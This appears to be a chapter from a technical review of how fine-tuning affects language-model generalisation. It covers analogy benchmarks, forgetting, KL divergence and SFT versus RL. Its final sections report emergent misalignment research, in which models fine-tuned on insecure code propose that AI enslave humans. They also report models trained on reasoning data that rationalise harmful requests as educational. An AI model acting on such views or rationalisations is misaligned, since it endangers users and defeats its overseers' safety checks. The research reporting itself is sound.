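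Lewis and Mitchell argue that the task doesn't require counting. A solver can say what follows c without knowing any letter's numerical position. It only needs to understand what a successor is and apply that idea to the order in the prompt, which is what they designed the permuted alphabets to test.

### What each side has shown

GPT-4 could give the next letter almost perfectly but could not give the distance between two letters. These tasks test different steps of the problem. To give the letter after c, a model has to find c in the list and copy what follows it. To solve the analogy, it must first work out from t and n that the step is one place. Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could apply a step, but not whether they could identify one. A comprehension check is conclusive only if it covers every skill the full problem needs.

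It is debatable whether recognising the step is a matter of counting or of analogy, but the counting explanation is more convincing for longer steps. When the step is two places, counting seems a fair description, so a failure there is weak evidence about analogy. When it is one place, the solver only has to notice that two letters are neighbours, and noticing how the two example strings are related is a large part of solving an analogy.

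The critics showed that GPT-3 and GPT-4, when answering directly, depended on the familiar alphabet in a way that people did not. The models may still have been capable of analogical reasoning, because the lack of some other skill could produce the same scores. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 with a code interpreter could find and apply a rule in an alphabet that was new to it. It scored nearly the same on a second new alphabet that they had never published, so leaked problems can't explain the result. But GPT-4 relied on the interpreter for this, much as the agents that wrote Brainfuck by way of Python relied on Python. The result also leaves open how GPT-4 solved the problems in the normal alphabet, where it did not need code.

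### A missing skill or a failure to transfer it

A later study comes closer to separating the two explanations. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave simple letter-string problems to 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four models. The same five problems appeared in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols.

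| Average score (%) | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children scored lower than GPT-4o and Llama on the Latin alphabet, but their scores did not drop when the alphabet changed. Every model did worse with each step away from the Latin alphabet.

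Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after a given one. Claude 3.5 did this well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%, so it had the skill but failed to use it in the larger problem. Llama did badly on this check with the symbols, so a missing skill may explain much of its 27% on the analogies. An evaluator could not have told these two cases apart from the analogy scores alone. The models had no trouble in any alphabet with rules that only repeat a letter, which require no knowledge of the order.

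The models could write at most ten tokens per answer, which ruled out any written working. The experimenters spelled out the Greek letters as "alpha", "beta" and so on, so the limit may have cut some of the longer Greek answers short. The check, like the one Lewis and Mitchell used, tests only whether a model can apply a step.

### A newer model and a different puzzle

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do with a permuted alphabet. A more recent experiment used puzzles from ARC, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. Models usually receive each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

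In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits with punctuation marks. GPT-5.2's score on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 77.2% to 63.2%, and in a second run from 80.8% to 67.1%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from 22.5% to 16.8% and from 23.5% to 13.5%.

The counting explanation doesn't apply here, because every cell stays in its place. Beger and colleagues think that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the digits. Alternatively, punctuation marks may break into tokens differently, which could make the grid harder to read. A comprehension check, such as asking the model to copy a grid or report its size, would help separate these explanations. The experiment was preliminary, and the drop may be smaller in the stronger models that have since replaced GPT-5.2. The best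 current models follow a stated redefinition of a symbol such as π almost every time, but that is a much simpler task.

### Correct grids from unintended rules

In their main study, Beger and colleagues asked what a correct answer shows. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Three models from 2025 had to give the output grid and explain the rule behind it in words. The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes: the intended rule, an unintended rule that still fits the demonstrations, and a rule that does not fit them.

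In one puzzle, colours are coded as arbitrary numbers, and the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the least frequent values, sorting them by number and returning the second smallest. On a row coded 3, 5, 8, both rules give 5, but on 5, 3, 8, the intended rule gives 3 and Claude's gives 5. Claude's rule depends on the numerical order of the codes, which is irrelevant to the puzzle, yet it gave the correct grid on the actual test.

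On the digit version of the puzzles, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 75.6%, slightly above the 73% that people scored with images. But o3's stated rule was unintended or wrong for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. The share was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4. The figure for people is less certain because the researchers could not classify almost a fifth of the rules people gave for correct grids. Excluding those rules raises the figure to about 9%.

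The error was in the opposite direction when the models received images. The table's figures for intended rules on digits combine the published rates for correct and incorrect grids.

| Share of all puzzles (%) | Digits: correct grid | Digits: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
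| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, often because they misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. For o3, the gap between digits and images is 46 points when measured by correct grids but only 17 when measured by intended rules. On digits, o3 led Claude by about 20 points in correct grids, but the two stated the intended rule equally often.

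A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer. The researchers found that the stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of the cases they examined, which rules out explanations unconnected to the output. But in the cases that matter most, two rules give the same grid, so a match can't show which one the model used. A further test grid for which the two rules give different answers, such as the row 5, 3, 8, would be better evidence.

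The classification also involves judgement. Pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a sample of rules. When the models attempted 48 of the tests three times each, their rules fell into the same class all three times in only about 54% of cases. People saw images, so they had no digits to sort, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts if given digits. An unintended rule fits everything the solver saw, just as "long sentences are bar" can fit a prompt about complaints, so it is not a mistake. It becomes a problem when someone takes the score as evidence that the solver learned the intended concept.

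### Reversing the roles of the words

An experimenter who trains the network can control which shortcuts are available and then look inside the network for the rule. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to complete one of two patterns. The network reads a three-word example and the first two words of a second one, then predicts the missing word. The experiment used numbered tokens, but invented words are easier to follow.

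| Pattern | Example | Second triple | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | dax wug dax | fep zim ? | fep |
| ABB | dax wug wug | fep zim ? | zim |

In the basic version, any word can play either role, so a word's identity doesn't indicate the pattern. The network has to compare the third word with the first two.

Li and Webb then used some of the words in only one role during training. Suppose dax and fep appear only as A, and wug and zim only as B. The network can ignore the first two words. If the third word is an A-word, the answer is the first word of the second triple, and if it is a B-word, the answer is the second word of that triple. This shortcut gives the right answer on every training prompt and on any held-out set from the same source.

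The reversed test swaps the roles of the two groups of words. The prompt "wug dax wug, zim fep" still has the pattern ABA, so the answer is zim. A network using the shortcut would answer fep, because wug, the word in third place, is a B-word. Networks trained with 100 words, each tied to a role, failed this test, while networks trained with a much larger vocabulary passed.

Passing is good evidence but doesn't exclude every shortcut. A network that always chose the word from the same group as the third word would also answer zim, without comparing the third word with the first two.

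### Swapping the role inside the network

Li and Webb therefore also changed the network's internal state. As a network processes a prompt, each layer holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for each word. The third word of the example shows which pattern applies, so the experimenters worked on its activation. They averaged it separately over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts, then subtracted one average from the other. Both sets of prompts used the same words, so anything specific to those words cancels and the difference reflects the third word's role.

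On a new ABA prompt, they changed the activation z of the third word in every layer at once:

z ← z − (ABA average) + (ABB average)

The prompt is still "dax wug dax, fep zim". If the network represents the role separately from the word and uses that role to choose the answer, it should now answer zim instead of fep. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the network switches to the answer the other pattern requires.

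The flip rate was 98% when no words were tied to a role. It fell as the experimenters tied more words to roles, and was near zero when all of them were tied. Ordinary accuracy stayed near its maximum throughout, so a held-out test set from the same source as the training data would not have distinguished the two extremes.

More varied training data had the opposite effect. With two patterns and no tied words, the flip rate was 0% for a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% for 100 and close to 100% from 500 upwards. With 100 words, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%. The ten patterns, such as ABABA and ABCCC, were also five words long instead of three, so the number of patterns may not be the only cause. The result still fits the failures of Zhao and colleagues' letter-string models, which had only two operations to learn from. Symbol tuning similarly makes it harder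 for a model to rely on particular words, because it uses a pool of about 30,000 labels.

These flip rates are from when the network's accuracy first reached 95%. With 50 or 100 words, the rate rose sharply if training continued long after that. On the 50-word task, a network with about half a million weights had a flip rate of 96% when it first reached 95% accuracy, compared with 0% for the standard network of 86 million weights. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore have different flip rates because of their size or the length of their training, as well as their data.

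A high flip rate is strong evidence that the network uses a representation of the role, because changing that representation changes the answer. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the network may rely on word statistics, as Li and Webb suppose, or it may represent the pattern in a form that this change does not affect. Li and Webb did not identify the method that the low-scoring networks used.

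### From small networks to large models

The same kind of analysis has found something similar in pretrained language models. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) describes three stages, each carried out by attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Heads in the early layers convert words into abstract variables based on how the words are related. Heads in the middle layers use the pattern in those variables to predict the next one, and heads in the late layers retrieve the word that belongs to it.

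Li and Webb's transformers developed only the first kind of head. They applied the rule to the second triple by a different method, so the small networks reproduce how large models infer a pattern but not how they apply it. Li and Webb suggest that the other two kinds of head may need more varied rules to develop, but have not tested this.

The training also differs in ways that could matter. The small networks were trained only on short patterns, and the experimenters controlled how often each word took each role. A large model learns from mixed text, in which most words favour some roles but can take others, and is then trained further. Nobody knows whether it also relies on word statistics early in training, or how long that stage would last for a given skill. The flip rates of 5% and 95% therefore can't serve as thresholds for a commercial model.

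Outsiders can't swap roles inside a commercial model, because they don't have its weights. They can do it with an open model if they can write pairs of prompts that use the same words and differ only in the rule. Such pairs are easy to write for ABA and ABB, but much harder for a task such as judging whether a review is a complaint.

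## Checking what a narrow training run did to other abilities

A model's other abilities need separate tests after narrow training, because it can learn a rule well enough to apply it to new wordings and symbols and still become worse at something else. The smallest symbol-tuned Flan-PaLM, for example, became worse at tasks with ordinary labels.

### Overfitting or a separate cost

The adder that replies "412" to the question about the Berlin Wall might still solve almost every held-out sum. One view is that this model has overfitted, because it has learned to answer every prompt with a number, which fits all 50,000 training examples but fails on almost any prompt that isn't a sum. On this view, gaining one skill by losing others isn't generalisation, because the model has only adapted to one kind of prompt.

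The rival view uses overfitting in its usual sense of doing much better on the training data than on held-out data from the same source. The adder has no such gap, because it can add numbers it never saw. Its forgetting is a side effect of the training and a separate matter from how far the new skill extends. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) make the same distinction in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They chose benchmarks unrelated to their training documents so that a lower score would indicate forgetting and not overfitting.

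The overfitting view fits the reply "412", where a habit from training has spread to a prompt where it doesn't belong. It fits the reply "1987" less well, because the model still gives the right kind of answer and has lost only the fact. Similar gains can also come with very different losses, so an evaluator has to measure both. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions from MMLU. SFT raised the model's score on those questions by 9.4 points and RL raised it by 8.4, but its average score on other tasks fell by 14.6 points after SFT and 0.2 after RL.

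### Choosing control tasks

A control task tests an ability that the trainer did not mean to change. One control task is rarely enough, because a model can lose one ability and keep the rest. For this reason, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) tests a model on common sense, factual accuracy, instruction following and code after training it on science questions.

The abilities a model acquired last seem to be most at risk. Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a collection of documents to teach it new facts. Its score for following instructions fell by nearly 15 points and its mathematics score by more than 25. Scores on harder knowledge and reasoning tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA hardly changed, so an evaluator who used only those tests would have missed the losses. The more a task's score had risen between the pretrained model and the finished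 assistant, the more it fell after fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9. They conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

### Counting lost and gained questions

Even on a well-chosen task, an average can hide forgetting. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
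| Right before | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If a model fails ten questions after training that it used to get right, but gets ten others right that it used to fail, its overall score doesn't change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare the model's answers to each question before and after training.

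Guessing complicates the count. If the questions have four options and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, it guesses wrong three times for each time it guesses right. The 30 wrong answers therefore suggest 10 lucky ones, which leaves 60 answers that the model really knew. Harmon and colleagues estimate the losses due to chance as

share of lucky answers before × share of wrong answers after = 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

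or three questions. Subtracting them leaves seven losses, and the same correction leaves seven gains.

This correction may be much too small. It gives a lucky answer only a 30% chance of being wrong the second time, the same as any other answer. But if training did not change the model's knowledge, the model will guess again on the same 40 questions, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. The expected number of chance losses is then 7.5, so a model that had forgotten nothing could easily get ten questions newly wrong and ten newly right. A model that always makes the same guess would have no chance losses. A more direct check is to run the base model twice with the same sampling settings as in the test and count how many answers change.

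### Losses and gains by training stage

Harmon and colleagues applied their corrected count to about 30 pairs of models on 12 public benchmarks. Each pair was a model before and after a stage of training. The table gives the lowest and highest totals at each stage, as percentages of all questions.

| Training stage | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4 to 12.9 | 4.2 to 6.3 |
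| Instruction tuning | 6.7 to 13.0 | 7.4 to 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4 to 21.4 | 6.7 to 15.4 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6 to 7.7 | 5.8 to 9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3 to 28.8 | 1.4 to 9.7 |

Most of these losses are smaller than earlier research on sequential training had suggested, and larger models usually lost less. In the last row, the totals range from almost nothing to more than a quarter of all questions, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the range. Broad training data seemed to help. OpenThinker2, a 32-billion-weight model trained on a varied mix of data, lost 2.9%, while two models trained on reasoning about code lost 14.9% and 17.7%.

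INTELLECT-2 has the lowest figure in the table. Its training probably changed the model very little, since it barely improved even on the mathematics that the training targeted. It still lost 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%, so differences of about that size may be noise. The noise is probably greater for weaker models, which guess more often.

The totals also combine subjects in which a model improved with subjects in which it got worse. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-32B gained 15.9% of the mathematics questions and lost 4.5%. In the category that Harmon and colleagues call culture, it gained 3.0% and lost 15.2%. That category contains only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about culture in general.

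### Lost habits that look like lost knowledge

Some of the largest losses may have little to do with knowledge. The models trained on code reasoning often put their answers inside Python code. When the options included numbers, a model might answer with the number instead of the required letter. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model that lost 21.4% after reasoning training, became worse at following the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Harmon and colleagues accept that these results depend heavily on how the answer extractor works.

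They also compared two ways of prompting models that had received more pretraining on code. With a plain chat prompt, such a model might answer a question about a US president and then carry on writing code, so the extractor missed the answer. The apparent forgetting was large with this prompt, but much smaller when the prompt included a few solved examples to show the format. The apparent loss of common sense in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* was the same kind of error.

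An evaluator can take the questions that the model answered correctly before the training but now gets wrong, and ask them again with examples of the required format. The examples should come from another subject so that they don't give away any knowledge. If the model now answers correctly, it has kept the knowledge and lost only the habit of answering in that format. That is still a problem for a user who types an ordinary question and gets Python back, but a better prompt or a little more training may fix it.

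### KL divergence and forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that would predict which training runs cause forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can in simulation. They tested the language models on six benchmarks of other abilities, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

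A higher learning rate often brings more of the new skill but also more forgetting, so a single run of each method would have been a poor comparison. The comparison therefore covered dozens of models trained with different settings and used the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and the old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tasks stayed nearly level with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

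The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. For two distributions p and q over the same answers,

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

It is zero when the two agree. Suppose a base model chooses among three answers, and the first two are correct. Two trained models both always choose a correct answer.

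| | Base model | Rescaled | All on the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer (correct) | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Second answer (correct) | 0.3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Third answer (wrong) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| D_KL(trained ‖ base) | 0 | 0.22 | 1.20 |

For the rescaled model, both ratios of new to old probability are 1.25, so the divergence is log 1.25, or 0.22 with natural logarithms. For the other model it is log(1/0.3), or 1.20.

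RL tends towards the rescaled model. The base model samples its own answers, and training makes the third one less likely. The first two earn the same reward, so they can keep their ratio of five to three. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that always succeed, this one diverges least from the base model. They also prove that RL converges to the nearest successful model under simplifying assumptions. The result of SFT depends on who wrote the training answers. If every training example uses the second answer, SFT pushes the model towards the last column.

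The proof and the table use D_KL(trained ‖ base), but the best predictor of forgetting was the reverse, D_KL(base ‖ trained). The reverse divergence is infinite for both trained models here, because they give no probability to an answer that the base model sometimes gives. Suppose instead that the trained models succeed 99% of the time, with probabilities of 0.619, 0.371 and 0.01 for the rescaled model and 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 for the other. The values are then 0.43 and 2.20, so the rescaled model is still much closer to the base.

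To test the prediction on many fully trained models, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image network. They first trained it to classify pictures of digits and clothes. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about clothes. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

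They also worked out which correct labels would keep the image network closest to its starting point, and used them for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. So SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL, provided its training answers are close to what the model would already have produced.

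### Answers sampled from the model itself

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). The table shows how many percentage points two of their models gained on the trained task and lost, on average, elsewhere. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
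|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

They attribute RL's advantage to *on-policy* data, which are answers the model itself generates during training. Removing the penalty that keeps an RL model near its starting point made little difference in most cases. A simpler RL algorithm learned less than GRPO but also forgot little.

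The model still forgot a great deal after rejection-sampled SFT when all the answers came from the initial model, but it forgot little or nothing when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

The first of these results does not fit easily with *RL's Razor*, because sampling from the base model and discarding the wrong answers produces the rescaled distribution in the example. But after training on IFEval, the divergence of Llama-3.2-1B from its starting point was 52.4 with SFT on those samples and 2.6 with RL. There were at most five sampled answers per prompt, so the model may have learned those particular texts and not the distribution they came from.

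Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across models, methods and tasks. Pooling the tasks probably lowers that figure, since the divergences on Countdown were far larger than those on MMLU for similar amounts of forgetting. But even within a single task, a larger divergence sometimes came with less forgetting. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU, SFT on the model's own earlier answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while SFT on another model's answers gave a divergence of 9.2 and a drop of 11.9 points.

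*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a narrower explanation of forgetting. Some tokens in SFT data contradict a confident prediction of the model, and training on them causes very large changes to the weights. Leaving those tokens out of training nearly eliminated forgetting. This is compatible with the importance of on-policy data, since a model rarely samples a token it gives almost no probability.

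### Cases where reinforcement learning forgets

RL does not always protect old abilities. In a simulation with simple bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found a larger effect in a real model. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which takes images and text, on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts.

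With SFT, the average score fell from 62.8%, measured just after training on each task, to 40.3% at the end of the sequence. With GRPO, it fell from 59.3% to 48.5%. The GRPO model finished at 15.3% on navigation, below the 20.8% it had scored before any training. On 11 general tests outside the sequence, the base model averaged 59.5%, the GRPO model 53.1% and the SFT model 44.9%. RL still caused less forgetting than SFT, but far more than it had in the single-task experiments.

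Luo and colleagues argue that KL divergence on the new task is the wrong quantity to control, because forgetting happens on the old tasks. For example, the adder's divergence on sums doesn't include the question about the Berlin Wall, so it could stay small even if the adder's answer to that question changed completely. Divergence on the new task can predict forgetting only if changes on that task tend to accompany changes on other tasks, which may be true for some pairs of tasks and not for others.

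They prove an upper limit on the loss that uses the old prompts:

loss on the old task ≤ B √(H · D / 2)

B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. The limit is loose. With scores from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.001 per token already allows the score to fall by 0.71. The limit is a reason to measure divergence on old prompts, but it is too loose to predict well how much a model will forget.

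The developer of a commercial model can't list every task the model could do before the training run. But they could at least compare the base model's answers with the trained model's on a fixed set of a few hundred ordinary user prompts, to check abilities other than the new skill.

### Misconduct that ability tests miss

Training can also change how a model behaves without removing any ability. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extend a result they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of its answers to new coding requests. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For instance, it might propose that AI should enslave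 humans when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

The experimenters asked eight open questions of this kind, used GPT-4o to judge the answers, and excluded incoherent ones. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after training. The experimenters call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

The effect did not appear in two control groups: models trained on secure code, and models trained on the same insecure code where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. So the flawed code alone was not the cause, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind it matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by identifying a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and was common to four unrelated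 kinds of harmful training data. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding it to the model without fine-tuning produced the misalignment.

This is closer to unwanted generalisation than to forgetting, since the model applied what it learned in narrow training to prompts where nobody wanted it. Many control tasks would not detect it. A general knowledge test has no questions that would reveal it, and a refusal test could also give normal results, because the models mostly continued to refuse openly harmful requests. However, the trained models differed from the controls on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and which *RL's Razor* also used. An evaluator also needs open questions about advice, power and honesty, and the base model's answers for comparison.

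The exact rates may be unreliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark therefore reports ability, coherence and refusals alongside misconduct, and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one. Training data is also rarely all harmful in practice. In one study that Betley and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code.

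Misaligned answers also became more common when the experimenters asked the models to answer in the form of Python code, as in the training data. Some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers only in this format. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o, which was trained on insecure code and then, in an attempted repair, on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. Its misalignment on the standard questions fell substantially, but it still gave some misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original coding data. An evaluator should therefore ask some of the questions about behaviour in the format of the training examples.

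## Deciding whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning generalises better

Reinforcement learning (RL) has done better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in several of the comparisons so far. When models recalled the training problems equally well, those trained with RL transferred more of what they had learned to new problems. They also usually lost fewer of their old abilities, perhaps because RL keeps a model's answers closer to those of the base model. Both results fit the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". They trained models on arithmetic and navigation tasks, then tested them with new written rules and altered images. The RL models handled the changes better than the SFT models.

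An experiment can't compare supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in general, only two training runs that use them. The runs usually also differ in how many answers the model learns from, who wrote those answers and how long training lasts. Any of these differences can determine which run appears to generalise better.

### The transferability index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 published models that developers had trained for mathematics. They sorted 12 benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning, and non-reasoning tasks such as conversation. For each group g they averaged the relative gains over the base model:

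ΔR(g) = mean of (score after − score before) / score before

The transferability index of a group outside mathematics is then

TI(g) = 100 × ΔR(g) / ΔR(mathematics)

An index of 50 means the average relative gain in that group was half the gain in mathematics. A negative index means the group got worse while mathematics improved.

In the survey's detailed table, all nine SFT models have a negative index for the non-reasoning tasks, and five of the six RL models have a positive one. But seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, while all six RL models started from pretrained ones. A model that already follows instructions well has more ability to lose, so we can't use this survey to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the starting model.

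Huan and colleagues therefore also trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, once with SFT and once with RL, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the answers, including its thinking. For RL, the model received a reward when its final answer was correct. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with SFT and to 53.8% with RL. The table shows the scores for the other two groups.

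| Benchmark | What it tests | Base (%) | SFT (%) | RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | hard science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HEAD-QA | medical exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
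| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | spotting invented content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

For the four non-reasoning tasks, the index is 29.3 for RL and −41.2 for SFT. For the four reasoning tasks, Huan and colleagues report 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT, but applying their formula to the scores in the table gives 83.9 and 85.7, which puts SFT slightly ahead. ACPBench accounts for most of both figures because scores on it rose from 10.7% to over 65%, a relative gain of more than 500%. Without ACPBench, the index is about 15 for RL and just below zero for SFT. RL therefore does better than SFT on three of the four reasoning tests, but the index is a poor measure of how much better.

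Dividing by the gain in mathematics also inflates the index when that gain is small. Another SFT model, trained on answers without the thinking, has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning. It gained about as much there as the first SFT model did, but its average relative gain in mathematics was only 18%. Evaluators should report the separate gains next to any such ratio.

The SFT model had also picked up a habit of thinking aloud, which appeared even when it was asked to write a resignation email. In that email, the RL model produced only 14 tokens that were not the base model's first choice, while the SFT model produced 158, including many like "Wait" and "Alternatively". This habit may annoy users and can also interfere with automated scoring.

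*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looks for the difference between SFT and RL in five component skills: calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and spotting errors. RL kept the five skills fairly even. SFT often raised calculation or error-spotting sharply while other skills fell below the base model's level. However, a model got credit for spotting an error only if it also wrote an explicit self-check, so some of the rise in that skill may come from phrases that SFT taught the model to write.

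### Dip and recovery

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that earlier experimenters had stopped SFT too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long answers generated by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of a large gain in mathematics, small gains in coding and science, and a loss in instruction following. When they continued to eight passes, scores on several tests outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. They call this *dip and recovery*.

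Early in training, the model's answers became very long and kept returning to unproductive ideas. Later they became shorter and more accurate. Unusually long answers are therefore a sign that a model may still be in the dip.

The result also depended on the training data. The table shows Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes through each of four datasets.

| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | IFEval (%) |
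|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long answers | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same answers without the thinking | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long answers | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The long mathematics answers with and without the thinking cover the same problems and end in the same write-ups, so both datasets should teach the same answer format. Training with the thinking raised the model's scores by 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and 18 in coding, while training without it raised them by only 4 and 3, so learning the format is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, teaches no science or programming, but training on it still improved the model at both. This suggests that the model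 had learned habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake.

After training on the human-written solutions, the model lost 17 points in coding and nearly 6 on GPQA-Diamond. An experiment using only that dataset would have confirmed the slogan. The base model also mattered. After training on the long answers, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 8.8 points on GPQA-Diamond but only 1.9 in coding. A model with 1.7 billion weights gained almost nothing or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long.

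More training can lower scores. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and ran 16 passes, scores fell again, even in mathematics. Successful training also made the models less safe. After training on the long answers, they gave harmful replies to many more of 300 harmful requests. The 14B model rationalised helping in 67.3% of its responses, for instance by describing the request as educational, compared with 31.0% after training without the thinking and 6.3% for the base model.

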